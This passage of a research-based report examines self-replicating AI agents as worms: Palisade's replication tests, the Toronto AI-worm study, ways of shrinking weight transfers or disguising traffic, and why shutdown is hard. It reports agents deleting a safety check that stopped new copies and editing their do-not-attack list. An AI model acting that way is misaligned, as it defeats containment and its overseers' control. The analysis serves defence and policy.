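The researchers also forecast when models with up to 30 billion parameters, which are small enough to split among TV boxes, would be able to do what GLM-5.2 did. The best of these models have improved by 13.7 points a year on ECI, an index that combines results from many tests of AI ability. At that rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

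The forecast assumes that two models with the same overall score are equally good at copying themselves. A small model might match GLM-5.2 on the index because it is good at mathematics and still fail at a long installation. Even matching GLM-5.2 at self-copying would only mean succeeding in a simplified test with open devices. The forecast is better evidence that small models are catching up than that an outbreak will soon be possible.

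### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade Research published a much faster scenario. Its online simulator uses the success rates and copying times from the experiment by Air and colleagues to project how an outbreak would grow. The Decoder reports that in one scenario, agents running Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours.

The arithmetic is consistent with the experiment. Growing from one copy to 13,000 takes log₂(13,000), or 13.7 doublings, so the number has to double about every 53 minutes. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, and their chain across three continents took about 54 minutes per link. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds at rate *s*, the total after 12 hours, or 16 attempts, is

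**copies = (1 + *s*)¹⁶**

With Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, this gives about 13,300. The result depends heavily on that rate:

| Success rate per attempt | Model with that rate | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 13,300 |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B | 96 |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B, first target | 16 |
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B, third target | 2 or 3 |

The 81% success rate applies only to the original Claude agent, because its copies run on Qwen3.5-122B. If the original kept succeeding 81% of the time and the copies 19% of the time, there would be about 65 copies after 12 hours.

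The scenario makes several other assumptions:

- **Targets never run out.** Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B needs a server with GPUs like the pair of H100s in the experiment, so 13,000 copies would occupy some 26,000 of them.
- **Every target is easy to find and break into.** This was true only of the experiment's prepared targets.
- **Nobody removes a copy.** Users of the simulator can change the number of targets, the network speed, the length of the outbreak and the success rate, but Air and colleagues list no setting for clean-up.
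- **The network is fast.** Sending 119 GB in 45 minutes requires at least 350 megabits per second, even if the agent spends the whole time on the transfer. At 100 megabits per second, a copy could complete only four transfers in 12 hours, which gives about 11 copies at the 81% success rate.

Palisade presents its figure as an upper limit, not a forecast. The figure does show that large files alone would not keep an outbreak slow if agents could find enough badly protected servers with fast connections.

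### Ways round the size limit

A newly infected machine can download an agent's weights from a public platform such as Hugging Face, as in some of the Palisade runs, instead of receiving them from the previous victim. This works only for models whose weights are already public. It spares the previous victim's machine a large upload, and the download may not stand out because many people download models for ordinary reasons. But the agent would depend on a service that somebody else controls, as Conficker depended on domain names. The platform could remove the file or block the machines that requested it. The agent could then look for the same file on other websites, since people often copy popular models.

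Many infected machines could also share one model. In the worm by Guan and colleagues, machines with little computing power send questions to infected machines with GPUs, according to CleverHans, the research group's website. Only the GPU machines need the weights, so the worm can spread to office computers and household devices that could never run the model. Sharing also gives defenders an obvious target, because cleaning one GPU machine could leave every computer that relies on it without a model. Defenders can trace the questions and answers to find that machine. The worm was still slow. Gizmodo reports that it took about five days to infect half of the test network, partly because it examined each target carefully.

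A third option is to call a model that a company runs on its own servers. The infected machine then needs only a small program and an account login, which attackers can steal. This would give a tiny worm the abilities of a leading model. However, the company sees every request, can train the model to refuse, and can close the account. A worm with thousands of stolen accounts would last longer, but it would still depend on a few companies.

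Finally, the worm could use a model already on the victim's machine. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes a prototype from the security company Dreadnode that does this. Like a self-copying prompt, such a worm doesn't need to transfer weights, but it can spread only where owners have installed a suitable model. Most computers don't have one yet, though that could change if software makers build models into ordinary products.

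All four methods reduce the amount of data that infected machines have to send one another. The first three also give defenders a central point to attack, which a self-contained worm lacks. An attacker could combine the methods, for example by using a hosted model until the company closes the account and then switching to a weaker local one.

### Conspicuous traffic

Sceptics argue that an agent this large would be hard to hide. The security specialist Watkins said in Live Science that copying a whole AI model differs from copying a small traditional worm because of the resources the model requires. In the last 45 minutes of Palisade's scenario, the agent would add almost 6,000 copies, which means sending about 700 terabytes at roughly 12 times Slammer's peak rate. Modern networks could carry this traffic, but companies that host GPU servers would probably notice it.

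Air and colleagues point out that such activity can be legitimate in a data centre, but it would stand out more on household devices. People often download several gigabytes to a TV box to watch a film, but the box has little reason to upload that much to a stranger's home. A model split among 15 homes would also send data between them constantly while it ran. 爱范儿 lists both kinds of traffic among the signs that an internet provider could detect.

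An agent could hide a transfer by making it slower. Sending the 4 GB of a compressed Llama 3.1-8B over a week would use about 53 kilobits per second, far less than a video call. But each new copy would then take at least a week. If owners or internet providers cleaned infected devices within five days on average, they would usually remove a copy that sent one file at a time before it finished sending the first.

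## Whether an adaptive agent differs in kind from a worm with fixed exploits

WannaCry tried the same exploit on every computer it found, so a single patch was enough to keep it out. An AI agent could instead study each machine and work out an attack for it, which would leave defenders without a fixed list of flaws to patch. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues published a test of an AI-driven worm they had built. They argue that this ability to adapt makes such worms a fundamentally new kind of threat.

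### The Toronto experiment

The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, set up an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's computers. Twenty-five ran Linux, four ran Windows, and four imitated devices such as a printer and a camera. Each had at least one planted weakness.

The worm ran on an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy and left it alone for seven days. It looked for other machines, tried to break into them and installed more copies, which did the same and shared any passwords they found. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

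| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Took full control of the machine | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a new copy there | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited 70% of the network. The paper puts this share at 73.8%, and Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) reported "nearly three-quarters", but 73.8% is the share of *identified* weaknesses that the worm exploited (23.1 of 31.3). Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* used the 62% figure, which is a better measure of spread because it counts only machines where a new copy started.

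Across all the machines in the paper's results, 337 of 996 individual attacks succeeded, or 34%. The paper also reports a success rate of 44%, which probably covers only attempts in which the agent had already identified the right weakness. In about two-thirds of the failures after the agent had identified the weakness, it chose a suitable attack but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a syntax error.

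The worm still took over most of the machines because its copies repeated their attempts. Testing one copy once against each machine would therefore have understated what all the copies could do together.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. The worm took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. The agents did not discover these flaws, but they could search a library of published vulnerability information, which included exploit instructions for two of the flaws. Like Gemini 3 Pro in the Fudan tests, the worm could use new instructions without retraining.

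Conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had a weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. The researchers also provided a pool of GPUs, so the copies did not have to run the model on captured machines. In a separate test, agents that already had full control of a machine with a GPU installed the model and started a copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

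Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, instead of doubling at regular intervals as Slammer's victims did. One likely reason is that all the copies in a run shared limited computing power, so extra copies did little to speed up the spread.

### What patching would have missed

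The strongest evidence for a difference in kind is the paper's inventory of weaknesses. Only 15 of the 33 machines had a catalogued software flaw of the sort that a manufacturer's patch fixes, and the patch for EternalBlue would have protected one of them. The other 18 had problems such as reused passwords, badly configured services or errors in a company's own programs, which would have remained even if an administrator had installed every patch.

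Tom Vazdar, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Live Science, put it this way: "Patch one hole, and it finds another."

Differences between machines also gave less protection than they did against Code Red II, which could not infect Windows NT. The Toronto worm took the Windows machines in 31 of 60 opportunities (four machines in each of 15 runs) and the imitation devices in 50 of 60. The lower rate on Windows suggests that variety still gave some protection.

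Agents can also correct some of their own faults. The error that held back the first version of Code Red lasted until someone released a corrected version. In the Toronto experiment, a safety check meant to keep the worm inside the laboratory wrongly made new copies quit on some machines. Several times, the agent that had installed a copy read the error message, found the check, deleted it and tried again successfully. The network's outer barriers still contained the worm.

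An agent could also shorten the time between when a flaw is published and when a worm uses it. WannaCry appeared four weeks after EternalBlue leaked. Guan and colleagues think an agent with an up-to-date library could use a new flaw within hours. Their experiment showed that the agent could follow the new information, but did not test how quickly a worm in the field would get it.

### How much earlier worms could adapt

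The contrast between adaptive agents and older worms depends partly on a simplified picture of the older worms. NotPetya moved through Maersk's patched computers with an administrator's stolen login, which contradicts Guan and colleagues' claim that patching a worm's fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. The Morris worm had four ways in, and Conficker's second version could guess passwords and travel on USB sticks.

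Conficker also changed during its outbreak, and Halstead and Righetti give it as their example of a worm that changes its code after release. But the important changes came from its makers, who sent out new versions when defenders blocked the old ones.

In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part in the study, says that earlier worms could only follow instructions, while this one "can learn". That is true in a limited sense, since the model's weights never changed during the experiment and agents learned only by keeping notes and sharing what they found. Like this worm, NotPetya reused stolen passwords, but it did so without AI.

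An agent needs some weakness in each target, just as a worm does. The Toronto worm used no previously unknown flaws. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy, told Live Science it was "technically correct and emotionally misleading" to claim that the worm could target almost any device, because any device with vulnerable software is open to attack. In U of T Engineering's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, recommends ordinary precautions. Installing updates, using strong passwords and turning on multifactor authentication each remove one way in, even if none of them stops the worm alone.

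Agents are also slower and less reliable at present. NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines at Merck in 90 seconds, while the Toronto worm averaged one machine every seven hours until it reached half the network. The Toronto worm also failed in 22 of 30 attempts on the machine with the EternalBlue flaw, which WannaCry's ready-made exploit could attack without reasoning. But reliability depends heavily on the model, as in the experiment by Air and colleagues, so this objection will probably weaken as small models improve.

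The prototype was also easy to notice. It scanned the network, repeated failed attacks and reused stolen logins in regular patterns. Michael Agee, an information technology professor, told Live Science that "even a basic monitoring setup" could detect some of this. The researchers had deliberately given it no means of hiding, so the experiment can't show how easy a criminal's version would be to detect.

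### Three borderline cases

**A worm with 100 exploits.** Suppose that each exploit works on a different random 1% of machines. The chance that at least one works on a given machine is

**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%**

Patching one of the 100 flaws everywhere would hardly change this figure, and patching 50 would lower it only to 39%. Patching against such a worm during an outbreak could be almost as hard as patching against an agent. Guan and colleagues reply that an attacker would need considerable engineering to turn a large collection of exploits into a reliable worm, and that fixed exploits work poorly against mistakes that vary between machines.

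A worm with fixed exploits differs from an adaptive agent in what defenders can learn from a captured copy. If the worm carries 100 exploits, defenders can find them all in its code, and it stops spreading once people have patched those flaws. Capturing an agent gives them its model and harness but no complete list of the attacks it might try. They could run the agent on a copy of their own network to see what it finds, but the result would apply only to that network and might miss some attacks.

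Skilled attackers have always adapted to their targets, so a worm can be as flexible as an agent if people direct its every move. But a team can attend to only so many machines at once, while each copy of an agent can plan its own attacks if it has enough computing power. Defenders can also try to cut the connection that the team needs to direct its worm, as the Conficker Working Group did.

Some attacks already fall between a worm with fixed exploits and an adaptive agent. Guan and colleagues cite a spying operation that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which its AI model Claude did 80–90% of the work and people intervened at only four to six critical points in each campaign. Claude did not spread as a worm, but the case shows that an adaptive attack may need few people.

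A program can contain a language model and still behave like an ordinary worm. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment on imitation Android devices, the agent reached every device through the same open debugging connection. The researchers did not test whether the agent would find another way in if that connection were closed, so the result is weak evidence of adaptation.

These cases suggest treating adaptation as a matter of degree and measuring it by how many machines a program can still infect after defenders close the routes it has used. WannaCry could infect almost none once everyone had installed the patch. A worm with 100 exploits would be able to infect fewer and fewer machines until defenders had patched all 100. A capable agent may have no fixed list of exploits, so there may be no set of patches that reliably ends the outbreak. For anyone planning an emergency patch, that is a practical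 difference in kind. It matters much less for other defences, such as cleaning machines and separating parts of a network, which work against both worms and agents.

### Blind spots that copies share

All copies of the Toronto worm used the same model, and some machines defeated nearly all of them:

| Main weakness of the machine | Attempts | Successes in 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A web application that ran visitors' commands | 15 | 15 |
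| Dirty Frag, a flaw published in May 2026 | 17 | 15 |
| Copy Fail, a flaw published in April 2026 | 23 | 13 |
| The flaw that EternalBlue exploits | 30 | 8 |
| A flaw in a web application's database queries | 49 | 1 |
| The flaw behind the 2017 Equifax data breach | 54 | 1 |

If every attempt had the average 34% chance of success, at least one of four attempts on a machine would succeed 81% of the time. The copies made between three and four attempts per run on the machine with the Equifax flaw, yet compromised it in only one run of 15. The six hardest machines accounted for 31% of all attempts but only 6% of successes. Retrying helps when an agent makes a random slip, but much less when every copy misunderstands the problem the same way.

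The copies may have failed on the same machines because those machines were hard for any attacker, rather than because of a weakness peculiar to the model. Some required several steps, such as recovering a password and then using it elsewhere. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that in studies comparing AI models, how much the models seem to agree depends on what the analyst would expect from independent ones, and that the apparent agreement can almost vanish under a different assumption. Similarly, the copies' shared failures would be striking if all 33 machines were equally hard, but if some were harder, that would explain most of the pattern. Running a different model on the same network would help to show whether the failures were due to the model or the machines.

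If the blind spots belong to the model, a population of identical agents has the weakness Geer and colleagues saw in a world of identical Windows computers. A defence that defeats one copy will probably defeat most of the others.

An attacker could respond by mixing several models, but this may add less variety than it appears to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how this similarity varies with developer, architecture and size. These studies did not test hacking, so their evidence about worms is only indirect.

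Shared blind spots could also help defenders who use the attacker's model. If a company runs the same model on its own network first, it will tend to find the weaknesses that the worm would find, and can fix them. The worm is also likely to miss the weaknesses that the company misses, but a worm with a different model might find them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of shared blind spots when one model writes, protects and tests the same software, because the model is likely to miss the same flaws at each stage.

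### Effects on reach, damage and knock-on losses

Adaptation affects all three parts of the sum for a worm's harm.

Adaptation increases the number of machines a worm could eventually reach, because an agent can try any machine with a weakness it knows how to exploit. But such a worm spreads slowly. The Toronto worm produced an average of 5.1 generations in seven days, or about one every 33 hours, and its slower branches took longer. Owners who cleaned their machines within a day would remove many copies before they had spread.

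That speed could rise suddenly if an agent stole an administrator's login. In one run, which the researchers left out of their results, they accidentally packaged administrator passwords for the whole network with the worm, and the copies shared them and spread rapidly. Much of the usual delay therefore came from breaking in.

The effect of adaptation on damage per machine is less certain. A fixed payload does the same thing on every machine. ILOVEYOU, for example, overwrote pictures regardless of their value. An agent could look for the most valuable data on each machine, or for backups, whose loss would make recovery much harder. The Toronto experiment measured control of machines, not damage, so it provides no evidence of how well an agent would find these targets.

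Trial and error can cause damage too. The worm failed about twice for every success, and some attempts left a program on the target unresponsive, so even a correct attack no longer worked. An agent might therefore disrupt machines it never infects, as Code Red II did.

Knock-on losses depend on which machines the agent reaches, and these can include industrial equipment. One of the Toronto machines imitated an industrial sensor, and the worm took it over in 13 of 15 runs. A real factory might have better protection, but its equipment would not be safe merely because it differed from an office PC.

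In principle, an attacker could also use an agent's judgement to limit collateral damage, by telling it to spare hospitals or stay within one country. The experiment gives reason to doubt that such instructions would hold. The researchers had given the worm a list of machines it must not attack, and at times an agent found the list and removed the address it was trying to attack. The network's outer barriers blocked these attacks, but a worm on the internet would have no such barriers around it.

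## Whether a population of agents could be shut down

Defenders have stopped many worms from growing, but they have rarely removed one completely. Conficker has been declining since about 2010 but still infects industrial sites. A population of self-copying agents would also be easier to contain than to remove, and a few surviving agents could be more dangerous than a few surviving worms. The copies of WannaCry on factory networks still depend on the exploit they carried in 2017. If an agent could look up new flaws, as the Toronto worm did, a few surviving copies might start a new outbreak whenever a suitable flaw appeared.

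### Countermeasures that worked against worms

The last column of this table is a judgement, since no known outbreak of self-copying agents has put these measures to the test.

| Measure | Result against worms | Likely effect on self-copying agents |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | Kept WannaCry out, but not NotPetya with its stolen logins | Close one route, though an adaptive agent may find another |
| Filters | Blocked Slammer's traffic and most email worms | Can catch large file transfers, unless the agent disguises or slows them |
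| Kill switches | Ended WannaCry's main outbreak within hours | Work only if the agent has one and cannot remove it |
| Seized domain names | Cut Conficker's makers off from their botnet | Can cut an agent off from its operator or a download site, but not from weights it carries |
| Network separation | Probably limited NotPetya's damage at WPP | Works about as well, because an agent also needs a connection |
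| Cleaning machines | Slow: Conficker infections took about 77 weeks to halve | Removes the copy, but other copies may break in again |
| Arrests | Caught Robert Morris and several hobbyists after they had released their worms | May deter people from releasing agents, but does not stop running copies |

Kill switches look like the least promising way to shut down a population of agents. Marcus Hutchins could stop WannaCry because every copy ran the same check and none could change it. In the Toronto experiment, agents sometimes found a built-in safety check that was stopping new copies and deleted it. A dependable kill switch would have to be somewhere the agents could not edit, such as the network's outer barriers, which held in that experiment.

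Network separation is more promising because defenders can use it without knowing how the attacker gets in. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists it among the measures that still block an adaptive worm, along with patching, cancelling stolen logins and isolating infected machines. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small sections and adopting "zero trust", under which a computer has to prove its identity and permissions for every request, even inside the company. They did not repeat the experiment with these defences, so they give no figure for how much of the spread the defences would prevent.

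Filters work best when every copy looks the same. In the Palisade experiment, Air and colleagues found that each copy had different file locations, startup scripts and settings, so a filter that recognised one copy's files might miss another's. The weights vary less, but finding them on a server is weak evidence of a self-copying agent because many people run the same open-weight models legitimately.

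### No central off switch

Researchers at Palisade and Anthropic warn that nobody could switch off a population of self-copying agents from one place. Air and colleagues write that an agent's escape would lead to "a growing, physically distributed population of autonomous agents". In most of their successful runs, a new copy needed nothing from outside once the transfer was complete, so disabling the machine that made it would not have stopped it. Zhou and Freeman write that with small models on household devices, "there's no centralized point to shut off".

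How easily agents could be shut down depends partly on the size of the model they run on. Nolan explains that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down more easily. No company controls where a small open-weight model runs. Guan and colleagues add that an AI company's usual controls, such as refusing requests or limiting their number, have no effect on a model running on a victim's machine. Regulators face a similar difficulty, because no single company supplies the model, the hardware and the harness.

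Slammer had no central off switch either, and people still contained it. Without a switch, defenders have to work machine by machine, but they can succeed if they clean and protect machines faster than the agents spread.

People who expect agents to survive a shutdown attempt imagine a population split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security. Police have found it hard to eliminate hacker networks organised this way. But cells that run the same model may make the same mistakes, so a method that exposes one could expose many. Sceptics also argue that companies and governments would still own most of the world's GPUs and would guard new ones more carefully, so the agents' share would shrink.

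Even if the agents survived, they might do little harm. Conficker lasted for years with few serious consequences. To cause a catastrophe, a surviving population would also need the ability to do great damage and a reason to do it.

### Computing power and money

An agent needs computing power, which it can rent or steal. The size of a population that rents its computers depends on how much its agents can earn. In November 2024 METR published an analysis of "rogue replication" that, according to Air and colleagues, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

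At $1 to $2 an hour for its GPU, one copy of Qwen3.6-27B costs about $8,800 to $17,500 a year to run. The table shows how many copies the proceeds of some past attacks would have paid for:

| Source of money | Amount | Copies it could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry's ransoms | $130,000 | 7 to 15 |
| Theft from Bangladesh's central bank | $81 million | 4,600 to 9,200 |
| Theft from a cryptocurrency exchange | up to $1.5 billion | up to 86,000 to 171,000 |

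North Korean state hackers carried out all three attacks, so the larger sums are a poor guide to what an agent of modest ability could steal. But an agent could also do paid work, and it would need to earn only $1 to $2 an hour to cover its rent. It may be harder to pass identity checks, which the models in RepliBench failed, and then to keep the accounts, because banks can freeze them and cloud companies can shut down the machines they rent out.

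An agent that breaks into computers avoids these checks. Guan and colleagues point out that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. However, the agent has to find suitable machines and keep control of their GPUs, which the owners may try to reclaim. The researchers also warn that a future worm could use logins for commercial AI services found on its victims' machines, though theirs did not.

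In May 2026, METR concluded that AI models could now start small unauthorised deployments inside the companies that built them, according to a podcast by Wiblin. A company could shut these down because it controls the machines, but its staff would first have to notice the extra copies.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, tested how fast defenders can patch when attackers also have capable AI. Security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The flaws let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) explains that because they were in PHP itself, they could expose websites built with WordPress, Drupal or Joomla.

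Technical details leaked before the patches were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before PHP released its fixes. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world, but many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

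Reports differ on how much damage followed. Arghire writes that "mass activity" began shortly after the patches came out. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Both accounts could be true if most of the early attempts failed. On 4 November, however, Ferreira (2026) wrote in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that the exploit "ravages servers". Attacks may have become more successful by then, or the wording may be too strong. The reports show that many people tried to use the flaws, but not how many servers they took over.

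The episode also shows that finding a flaw is only part of fixing it. Ferreira reports that a small team of PHP's maintainers had known about the problem for two years. Arghire (2026) writes in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw reopened the same line of attack about a month after the emergency fixes.

### The race between patching and spread

A simple model shows how much patching speed matters. Suppose that an agent depends on a single flaw and that infections double every *d* days at the start. Owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every *h* days, but nobody cleans infected ones. The outbreak slows as fewer vulnerable machines remain, and the number of infections ends up multiplied by

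**total growth = e^(*h*/*d*)**

If 90% of users install a patch within two weeks to three months, the range that Halstead and Righetti consider plausible, *h* is between about 4 and 27 days. The two ends of that range give the following results:

| Infections double at first every | Growth if 90% patch in two weeks | Growth if 90% patch in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | about 2-fold | about 230-fold |
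| 2 days | about 8-fold | about 770,000-fold |
| 1 day | about 70-fold | Limited only by the number of targets |

If the number of copies doubled every two days, quick patching would nearly stop an outbreak, but slow patching would let one copy become hundreds of thousands. If an early leak gave the agent a four-day head start, like the one the first PHP attackers had, it would double twice before anyone could patch, and every figure in the two-day row would be four times as large.

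The model is too optimistic about an agent that can switch to other weaknesses once owners have patched the first.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders can search their own networks using the same abilities a self-copying agent would have. Guan and colleagues propose that organisations use AI for *penetration testing*, in which an authorised tester tries to break in, and for *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. They also propose using AI to check that reported flaws are real and that patches fix them. They want forecasts of when patches will arrive, so organisations can judge how long they will be exposed. Removing unnecessary software from each machine would leave an agent fewer flaws to try.

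These proposals suit an attacker as slow as the Toronto worm, because a company would have time to find and fix some weaknesses during an outbreak. Guan and colleagues expect that time to shrink as models become faster and cheaper to run.

Defenders would benefit most if they got capable models first, but the head start would help only if computer owners installed fixes before it ended. Halstead and Righetti report that some of their survey respondents thought releasing a model's weights afterward would undo much of the benefit.

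Import AI (2026) suggests a bolder defence, in which people release their own agents onto the internet to act as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. These agents could reach machines whose owners never respond to warnings. But the people releasing them would be taking the same gamble as Morris, that a program meant to do no harm would behave as planned across thousands of computers. They would probably also face legal trouble, because the agents would enter computers without authorisation, as his worm did.

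### Self-replication in safety frameworks

Several AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities in a model would require stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues trace how two of these frameworks have given self-replication less weight:

- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** at first listed autonomous replication as an ability that would trigger ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require them. Version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely.
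- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** moved it in version 2, in 2025, from the abilities that OpenAI tracks to those it only researches.

A model that can copy itself may still need safeguards for other reasons. Halstead and Righetti note that several companies have committed to reducing catastrophic cyber risks, and those commitments might cover an agent that can break into well-defended computers. They might not cover one that spreads through poorly protected household devices, because that takes less hacking skill. The companies' frameworks also apply only to their own models, and the agents that have copied their own weights in tests ran on open-weight models from other developers.

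California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models by law to publish such frameworks for catastrophic risks and follow them. The European Union requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test for systemic risks and reduce them.

Guan and colleagues told several Canadian government bodies about AI-driven worms before publishing their study, and they call for researchers, security specialists, companies and governments to work together. Their proposals mostly concern prevention, detection and safer research. An emergency plan for an outbreak would also have to settle who can order a cloud company to shut down a customer's machines, who can ask hosting sites to remove a model, and who contacts the owners of infected devices.

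The Conficker Working Group had to work out similar arrangements during the outbreak and announced itself about 12 weeks after the worm appeared. If agents doubled every two days, there would be far less time to make such arrangements.
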